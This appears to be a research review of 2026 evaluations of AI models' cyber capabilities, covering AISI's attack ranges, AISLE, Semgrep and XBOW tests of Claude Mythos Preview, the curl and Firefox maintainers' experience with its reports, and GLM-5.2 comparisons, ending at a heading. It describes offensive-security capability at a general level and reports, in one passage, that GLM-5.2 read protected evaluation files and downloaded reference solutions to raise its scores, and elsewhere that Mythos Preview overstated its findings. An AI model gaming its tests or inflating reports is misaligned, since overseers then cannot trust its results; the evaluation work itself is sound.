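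Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that lead comes from the three complete runs. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The model did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary IT systems.

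AISI also acknowledged that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The score was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so it is a lower bound on what the model could do on these ranges.

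That judgement is narrow and hard to overturn. Another model's success would not change the fact that Mythos Preview completed three runs. A sceptic would have to show that those runs involved cheating, hints or human help. The sceptical replies instead disputed Anthropic's suggestion that its model was exceptional.

### Eight other models and one FreeBSD flaw

The best-known reply, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, came within two days. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. He gave the faulty FreeBSD code to eight cheaper models, and all eight spotted the flaw and rated its severity high or critical. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. But the eight also included the much larger DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion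 at a time.

The models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them only the faulty function and told them what the function was for and which value in it came from the network. Each model answered one request without tools, so it could not run anything. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours before producing its attack.

The hint was stronger for the OpenBSD flaw. The flaw depends on a counter wrapping round to the beginning after it passes its maximum, and the prompt told the models to consider wraparound. Only one of the eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort takes such reversals as evidence that ability in security is "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and very bad at a similar one.

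After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the original and repaired versions through the models and added the results to the article. Six models judged the repaired code three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, was right every time on both versions. The others often called the function vulnerable even after it was repaired, so their success on the original code is weak evidence that they understood it. Fort concedes that the prompt probably encouraged them to find a flaw.

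False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model always flags the faulty one but also flags two thirds of the sound ones. It would flag 667 functions, 666 of them wrongly. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function differs from the faulty one by only one added check. But a person or another program would still have to sort the reports.

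Fort answers that a good system around the model is meant to do this sorting. That is reasonable, and Carlini and colleagues also used a second pass to filter reports. But Fort's test did not include such a system, so it could not show that one would work with these models.

The models did not have to build an exploit either. Fort asked them how an attack might work, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody tested the ideas. Fort thinks Mythos Preview may be ahead at this stage, and says the test does not show that open models can find and weaponise the flaw by themselves. The result shows that cheap models can recognise a fairly simple flaw in a function that somebody else has picked out. This is one part of the job, and Anthropic had claimed that its model could do all of it alone.

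AISLE has a commercial interest in concluding that "the moat is the system, not the model", because it sells such a system. In its favour, Fort published the full transcripts and reported the embarrassing results on repaired code.

### Taking away the hints

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, repeated the exercise, giving the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs each for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, first on the whole file containing each flaw and then on the faulty function alone. Semgrep concluded that none of the five found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints".

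The models did better in Semgrep's own results than that suggests. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all recognised the nature of the flaw in every run. They missed full marks because Semgrep also required details such as the size of the overflow. For DeepSeek, Semgrep's text and tables give different results. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function first and explained part of the mechanism in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after reporting a different bug.

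The whole-file results for OpenBSD support Semgrep better. Opus 4.6 and Gemini never named the right function. Qwen named it in all eight runs, but as its main finding only once. Still, eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw, because a model with a 10% chance of finding it in each run would miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

Another company, Vidoc Security, got further with the same kind of public model. In its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly reproduced the findings in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

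Fort also answered the complaint about hand-picked code in *System Over Model*, which describes a deliberately simple scanner that used cheap models to work through the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and detected the showcased FreeBSD flaw. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, reports that the model was GPT-5.4 nano and the cost was under $100. Clearbluejar reran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw on the first run, though a second run qualified that result. Fort's full-kernel scan is better evidence for Fort's position than the original test, because the scanner had to do some of the searching.

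All of these tests used the same FreeBSD flaw, but the models started from very different places:

| Test | Models | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Hundreds of kernel files | Found the flaw and built a working attack |
| Fort, first test | Eight cheaper models | The faulty function, with context | All eight spotted the flaw |
| Semgrep, function | Five models, eight runs each | The faulty function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the flaw in every run |
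| Semgrep, whole file | The same five | The file containing the flaw | Only GPT-5.4 ever named it first, in two runs |
| Fort, scanner | GPT-5.4 nano | The full kernel | Detected the flaw |

AISLE and Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview in their own tests, so nobody knows how often it would have succeeded with Semgrep's prompt and eight attempts. Anthropic's finds also came from a long search, and the company had a strong incentive to publicise its successes. These tests can show that other models are better than people thought, but they can't measure how far ahead Mythos Preview is.

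### Fort turns to real flaws

In June 2026 Fort made a stronger argument that did not depend on the small tests. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares flaws that the two companies found in widely used software and that the software's maintainers confirmed. Fort claims that AISLE's full system, which runs on widely available models, matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but makes no such claim about building exploits.

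AISLE's record is impressive. It found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026. In the April release, AISLE got credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, Fort counts three flaws for each company, though AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been patched. Fort also cites a disappointing Mythos scan of curl, a data-transfer tool, but the verdict of curl's maintainer needs separate discussion.

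The FreeBSD tally is slightly uncertain. The June article includes the showcase flaw from March in Anthropic's three, but Fort counts three from the April advisories alone in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, which would make Anthropic's total four. The exact score hardly matters, because a count of public credits is a poor measure of ability. It depends on how long each company searched, how much it spent and where it looked. It also leaves out flaws that are still secret, and Anthropic said in April that almost all of its finds were still secret.

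People were also involved on both sides. AISLE researcher Joshua Rogers used the company's system to find the FreeBSD flaws it reported, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used Claude. The record shows what skilled people with well-built software can find in real programs, and that maintainers accept the results. Unlike a test on a single function, this is real-world evidence. It may also suggest uplift, but there is no comparison group. It provides little evidence of what any of AISLE's models could do alone, and none about breaking into a network.

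Fort's evidence is useful to a company deciding how to protect its software, because a defender can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But it gives AISI no reason to revise its April judgement, which was about attacks that a model carried out alone.

### XBOW's evaluation

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, did have access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had invited it to assess the model. This made XBOW less independent than Semgrep but much better placed to measure the model itself. Ten of its experts took part, and *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported the results on 12 May.

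XBOW's main benchmark consists of open-source web applications frozen at versions with a known flaw. The model has up to 80 actions, such as running a script or one of XBOW's attack tools, and passes only if it proves it can exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 58 flaws for every 100 that Opus 4.6 missed, and 45 for every 100 when both models also had the source code. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model, was smaller.

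These results cover a whole short task, from finding a flaw to proving it can be exploited, but with help from XBOW's agents and tools. The flaws were already public, so some may have been in any of the models' training data. XBOW's testers also found new flaws in other open-source software, and memorization cannot explain those findings.

The model was weaker on live websites than its skill at reading code might suggest. Many flaws appear only when a site is running, because they come from its configuration or from how individually safe parts interact. Even on XBOW's benchmark, where every flaw was visible in the code, removing access to the live site reduced the model's performance more than removing the source code. This matters for the official judgement because an outside attacker usually sees the site but not its code. XBOW sells tools for testing live sites, so it has a commercial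 interest in this finding.

Ziegler also reports mixed judgement. The model overstated the practical importance of its findings, and it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. When judging whether a script could run without harming the target site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The older and much smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. Mythos Preview tended to apply rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. Such misjudgements are a serious fault in a product that tests customers' websites. A criminal would care less about damaging the target, although clumsy commands could still alert its owner.

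Mythos Preview's last weakness was its cost. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and it was not the best value on XBOW's benchmarks. For many jobs, XBOW would rather run GPT-5.5 for longer. This makes Mythos Preview less important in practice, but a well-funded attacker could use it anyway.

### The newer checkpoint

AISI tested the model again in May, using a newer checkpoint (a version saved during training). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

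Six completions against three is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would split nine successes in 20 runs at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The three completions of Cooling Tower are enough on their own to show that the model can do it. They also confirm that AISI was right in April not to conclude much from the earlier failure.

The two checkpoints explain part of the public argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. People who compared the early version with GPT-5.5 correctly saw little difference. AISI's first report therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

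In May AISI also reported how quickly models were improving. Like METR, it estimated the length of task that a model can complete, known as its time horizon, but it required 80% reliability rather than METR's 50%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of an expert's work.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

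In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or growth of nearly 6 times a year. The revision came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so excitement over that model cannot explain it. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks gave a similar figure, 4.2 months.

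Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run, even with the low token limit, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. The estimates at the top of the scale are very uncertain because there are so few long tasks and only a few timed human attempts at them. AISI also did not conclude whether the two models had started a faster trend or made a one-off jump.

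### Which reading held up

AISI's actual claim held up well, on evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's account of its own model. The newer checkpoint did better on the same ranges, and GPT-5.5, another developer's model, also carried out the whole attack. By the time AISI reported on Zero Energy on 1 December, two OpenAI models were completing a harder range in every finished run.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also supports Anthropic's claim of a large jump in exploit building, with results on two new academic benchmarks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control of the targeted program with 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to do this succeeded with two flaws, using a private scaffold. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw 157 times, against 15 for Opus 4.6.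 This test gave both models the flaw to start from and switched off some of the software's defences, so it covers one part of an attack. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's academic developers checked those results and transcripts.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The estimate draws on results from AISI, XBOW and Anthropic, so it is a useful summary of the evidence but doesn't separately confirm it.

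The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

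Semgrep's later *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* points the same way. Mythos came 15th out of 17 configurations at finding one kind of web flaw, in which a user can reach somebody else's data by changing an identifier. The ranking is unreliable because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and tested it inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, it suggests that a model can lead on exploits and be ordinary at other tasks.

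The sceptics were also partly right that Mythos Preview was not unique. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in April, so a few points mean little. But GPT-5.5 was another leading commercial model, so its result does not support the claim that small or open models were just as capable.

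Official tests went against the idea that cheap open models had matched Mythos Preview in April. In July, AISI tested open-weight models and found the better one level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and with the still older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges. If the cheap models had matched Mythos Preview, a stronger open model should have done better than that three months later. Fort had never claimed that the cheap models could run a whole attack, but anyone who read the eight-out-of-eight result that way was wrong.

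Neither side has settled what Mythos Preview could do against a well-defended network. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI has since tried frontier models on a real system, AISI's own cloud platform. The models looked for faulty settings on behalf of the platform's owners, which is a different task from breaking in while defenders try to stop them. Zero Energy added stronger security controls, but AISI's published result there is for OpenAI's models.

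## curl and Firefox: what software maintainers found

Software maintainers judge AI models by the reports they receive. For each flaw a model has found, they have to work out whether it is real, how much harm it could do and how to fix it. In 2026 the maintainers of curl and the Firefox browser, both widely used, published what happened when Anthropic's models searched their code. The results look contradictory, since Claude Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

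### One vulnerability in curl

curl moves data over the internet for other programs, including those in phones, cars and games consoles. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, but weeks passed and the access did not come. Somebody who already had the model ran the scan instead and sent over a report, which arrived on 6 May. Stenberg therefore judged the model's output without choosing the prompts or watching it work.

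The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Helper copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code before recording it. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and almost all were real.

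Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than those tools had.

That comparison favours whichever tool is used first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI tools can find, and maintainers fix 80 that the early tools find. A new model that could have found 95 of the original 100, including those 80, would report only 15 and look far worse than the tools it outperforms. The comparison also sets a single scan against months of work with several products. A fairer test would have run one of the older tools again on the same version of the code.

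Stenberg acknowledges in the post that later tools naturally find less because the easy bugs have gone, and that bug counts can mislead because some bugs matter more than others. He also notes that curl is only one repository and that the model may be much better on other software. With those caveats, his finding is sound but modest: one scan with Mythos Preview added little to what other AI tools had already done for curl. The conclusion "primarily marketing" goes further than this evidence supports, because Anthropic's most striking claims were about building working attacks, which the curl scan did not test.

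### What the scan missed

Despite the short list of findings, curl still had many flaws. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low, and one had been in the code since 2001. AISLE (2026), which found six of the 18 and sells a rival system, says Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a wave of research on curl.

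Stenberg had planned to publish the Mythos finding in that release, so the other 17 presumably came from elsewhere. If all 18 were in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, the scan found about 6% of them. The true share might be higher, because the project may have fixed some of them before the scan.

A much more serious flaw came to light in September. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service, OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The project rated it High, the second-highest of its four levels, rather than Critical because a successful attack would be extremely difficult in practice. curl had published only two other High vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

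The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reports that the flaw had been in every release since February 2025. The flaw was therefore present in May, when the Mythos scan listed the affected part of curl as covered but reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

Mythos Preview may still have been able to find the flaw. This was a single scan, and Anthropic's searches of other software had taken far more runs (about a thousand for OpenBSD). Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model OSS Scanner uses, so the same model might have found the flaw in September. But the miss undermines any inference from May's short list about the model's limits or curl's safety.

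### Forty-five reports in November

In late October a curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, which runs on Anthropic's machines and scans important open-source software. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers had not yet analysed the ordinary bugs when Stenberg (2026) published their verdicts on the 45 vulnerabilities in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

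| Maintainers' verdict | May, Mythos Preview | November, OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Just a bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested repair would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The share of claims the maintainers confirmed fell from 20% to 11%, while the share that pointed to some real fault rose from 40% to 91%. Neither change means much, because the May report put about twenty bugs on a separate list. If those count too, roughly 22 of its 25 findings (88%) were real faults. Moving minor bugs from one list to the other is enough to raise or lower a scanner's confirmation rate.

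There are other reasons not to treat the two scans as a before-and-after test. The model may have changed between them, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how. The code had changed, since one release between the scans contained 302 bug fixes. The project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability and begun to reject low-severity claims that it would once have accepted.

*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains why the standard became stricter. AI models were combining curl's many options in sequences that no real program was likely to use, and reporting each oddity as a vulnerability. The project considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided it couldn't. A confirmed vulnerability gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, and if curl refused to issue one for a real flaw, somebody else could do so on appeal. Stenberg resolved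 to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any actual user. Under May's standard, the maintainers would probably have confirmed more than five of the November reports, though nobody knows how many more.

Stenberg thought the November reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The maintainers classed 80% of them as just bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Stenberg wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained this trivial.

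Yet a service of the same name had found the High-severity flaw seven weeks earlier. A maintainer deciding whether to keep receiving reports has good reason to look at the typical one, but the best finding matters more for assessing how dangerous a model could be, because an attacker can ignore the other 44.

### 271 bugs in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began working with Anthropic's models in February. A first pass with Claude Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security bugs, 14 of high severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. According to its announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found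 in that trial.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published two weeks after the announcement, reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. This contradicts SecurityWeek, which inferred in April that many of them were probably minor. Some observers also suspected that the total was inflated because the official advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude, but those came from separate, earlier work by Anthropic. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff and tools under a few shared CVE numbers, and three such numbers covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150.

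Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each bug, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), which warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 CVEs, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 150 fixed more than 300 flaws but had only a little over 40 CVEs, so the fourfold difference in CVEs does not mean that the later release fixed four times as many flaws.

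The month's total is better evidence of a real change. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. The 423 include the 271 from Mythos Preview and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla found the other 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by other means, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 300 of the 423.

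The better model explains only part of the rise from 22 bugs to 271. Between the two efforts, Mozilla also built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing equipment. Each copy of the model worked on one file and had to produce a test case that triggered the suspected bug. Other parts of the system removed duplicates and passed the results to engineers. Mozilla says both the models and its techniques for using them improved dramatically. It had already found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities by running Opus 4.6 in its scaffold, and it says switching to a stronger model improved every stage. But it has not published counts for the two models on the same code with the same scaffold, so nobody can say how much each improvement contributed.

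The requirement for a working test case probably explains much of the quality. Mozilla's early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical. The May scan of curl also relied on reading code, according to the description of its method, and three of its five claimed vulnerabilities were false alarms.

### Why one project found so much more

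Mozilla's 180 high ratings and curl's one low rating are not on a common scale, because the two projects define severity differently. Mozilla rates a bug high if it causes certain kinds of memory error during normal browsing. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any such bug, and generally doesn't build an attack to check. This is a sensible rule for a company that wants to fix bugs quickly, but it means the rating is based on the symptom. curl's maintainers consider how likely a flaw is to harm real users, and they took the difficulty of an attack into account even for September's serious flaw.

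However, different standards can't explain the whole gap between one and 271. Many people attributed the curl result to curl being among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. Stenberg's *The pressure* replies that this came from decades of work and not by accident. That is fair to curl's developers, but it doesn't make the comparison sounder, since what a scan can show doesn't depend on why its target is hard.

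Firefox is a hard target too. Its developers and outside researchers had fuzzed it for years, and Mythos Preview still found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. The more important difference may be that several AI tools had already searched curl for most of a year, while Mozilla's large-scale AI search had just begun. Mozilla also gave the model tools to test suspected bugs and had a large team to handle the results. These differences probably all contributed, but no experiment has separated their effects.

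A model that finds a serious flaw in code that experts and other tools have already combed through must be good at finding flaws. Finding little is much less informative, because the model may be weak or there may be little left that any tool could find. Mozilla saw this in its logs, where the model had repeatedly tried and failed to use one route out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a web page. Mozilla had closed that route with an earlier design change, so the failures reveal more about Firefox's defences than about the model.

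Neither project's results show how the model would do against neglected software, which many attackers would choose. In the same post where he dismissed the hype, Stenberg wrote that Mythos, or many of its competitors, will probably find a huge number of flaws in any project that has not yet used AI tools.

### What maintainers can and cannot measure

Two measures from statistics help to explain how this evidence differs from an institute's. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing flaws that it finds:

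$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all reports}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all flaws in the code}}$$

Maintainers can measure a scan's precision because they check every report, but they can't measure its recall because nobody knows how many flaws remain. The 6% recall estimate for the May scan was possible only because other people soon found more flaws, and it would fall further with each additional flaw found that predated the scan. By 17 November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

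Unlike a software maintainer, an institute that sets capture-the-flag tasks knows what there is to find, so it can measure how often the model succeeds. But the model is barely penalized for a wrong flag, and no engineer has to spend time investigating it. AISI's result for Mythos Preview on expert tasks therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise in a real program.

Precision for November was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if any real fault does. Stenberg wrote in October that AI models were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, but that human reporters were too. Invented reports, once a serious problem, had practically disappeared since the spring, and the new problem was the volume of mostly accurate ones.

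Accurate reports can take more work than bad ones, because maintainers can't discard them. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each one, Stenberg had to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a repair, trace when the flaw first appeared and, if it was a real vulnerability, write a public advisory. This took almost all of his time, and the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its maintainers could recover. Mozilla, a far larger organisation, needed code from more than 100 people to deal with its own bugs. No institute's benchmark measures this work, although it affects whether defenders benefit from a model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

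Maintainers can usually say much less about exploitation. Most real attacks on Firefox combine several flaws, because one flaw normally gets an attacker only as far as the sandbox. Some of the bugs Mozilla published were ways out of the sandbox, and for those the model was allowed to assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process. Mozilla's count is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can find and trigger serious faults in a complex program, but it doesn't show how often the model could complete a whole attack on Firefox. AISI's judgement was about whole attacks, so neither Stenberg's scepticism nor Mozilla's enthusiasm is direct evidence for or against it.

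Maintainers also rarely compare models under equal conditions, since their aim is to repair the software, and every repair changes the test for the next model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports vulnerabilities found in November, after Mozilla had spent months removing bugs with other models. Finding 81 more is impressive, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's model is better or worse than the one that found 271 in April. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same earlier version of Firefox, with the same tools and budget, and having the same engineers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

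## GLM-5.2: six testers and one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, so outsiders could test the same version as government institutes. Two institutes (CAISI and AISI), three companies (Irregular, Semgrep and Graphistry) and the security researcher Noah Lebovic have compared the model with American ones.

The testers' conclusions sound incompatible but may not conflict, because the testers gave GLM-5.2 very different tasks and Anthropic has several Claude models of very different ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and well below that of the best American models. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude. A Wall Street Journal headline said that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity.

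### The developer's claim

Z.ai's release post, *GLM-5.2*, places the model's agentic coding ability (writing software with tools over many steps) roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 when each model uses a similar number of tokens. Z.ai published no hacking results, so its claim doesn't conflict with anyone's cyber tests.

Z.ai's coding results for GLM-5.2 conflict with CAISI's. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard coding benchmark, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. The two benchmarks test different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on Terminal-Bench's answers.

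Still, private tasks have a particular advantage for testing this model because, according to Semgrep, Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 games its tests more than its predecessor, GLM-5.1, did. During training, GLM-5.2 read protected evaluation files and downloaded reference solutions to raise its score, so Z.ai had to build a guard against this.

### Who tested what

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short tasks and whole simulated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) adds open-ended research on real software. Graphistry's figures appear in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) gives scores only for GLM-5.1.

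| Tester | Task | Compared with | Scaffold and budget | Sample | Private tasks? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding, no cyber tests | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | – | – | – | Between the two |
| CAISI | Building exploits, capture-the-flag | Opus 4.6, on a combined scale | Inspect's standard agent, 300 messages or 1M weighted tokens | 41 flaws, 285 challenges | No | Similar |
| AISI, narrow tasks | Single security skills | Opus 4.6 | No special tuning, 2.5M tokens | 70 tasks, 5 attempts each | AISI's own | Similar |
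| AISI, ranges | Whole attacks | Opus 4.5 | No special tuning, 100M tokens | 10 runs on the main range | AISI's own | Similar |
| Irregular | Short tasks, long scenarios, real targets | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Self-hosted, scaffold not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Similar range, less reliable |
| Semgrep | Finding one kind of web flaw | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8/4.7 | Simple harness, against Claude Code | One run | Public software | Ahead |
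| Graphistry, via eWeek | Security investigation | Claude Opus and others | Louie.ai for Claude Opus | 59 tasks | Unclear | Best open-weight model |
| Lebovic | Finding and exploiting flaws | Opus 4.6 | 5M and 25M tokens | 10 scenarios, one run | Yes | GLM-5.1 ahead |

### Short tasks

GLM-5.2 scored clearly below the leading American models on CAISI's two current cyber tests. On ExploitBench it earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The test gives partial credit, so GLM-5.2 did not necessarily complete attacks on a fifth of the flaws. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

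CAISI did not publish scores for Opus 4.6 on these two tests. The match with Opus 4.6 comes from CAISI's combined cyber scale, so it is an estimate.

AISI compared the two models directly on 70 narrow tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, though eight tasks are too few to establish a precise match at the expert level. The small token budget doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison, because AISI matched the open models to the same closed ones on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens allowed on each.

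Refusals probably don't explain GLM-5.2's scores either. The model refused most openly malicious questions in CAISI's safeguard tests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks. AISI also says that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models.

Irregular reached much the same judgement with its own tasks. GLM-5.2 solved three Atomic tasks that required several steps of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of plan when the first approach failed. On short tasks, Irregular thought GLM-5.2's technical depth was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three solved tasks mean little without knowing how many were in the set, but the comparison is useful because Irregular is the third tester to compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

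### Long attacks

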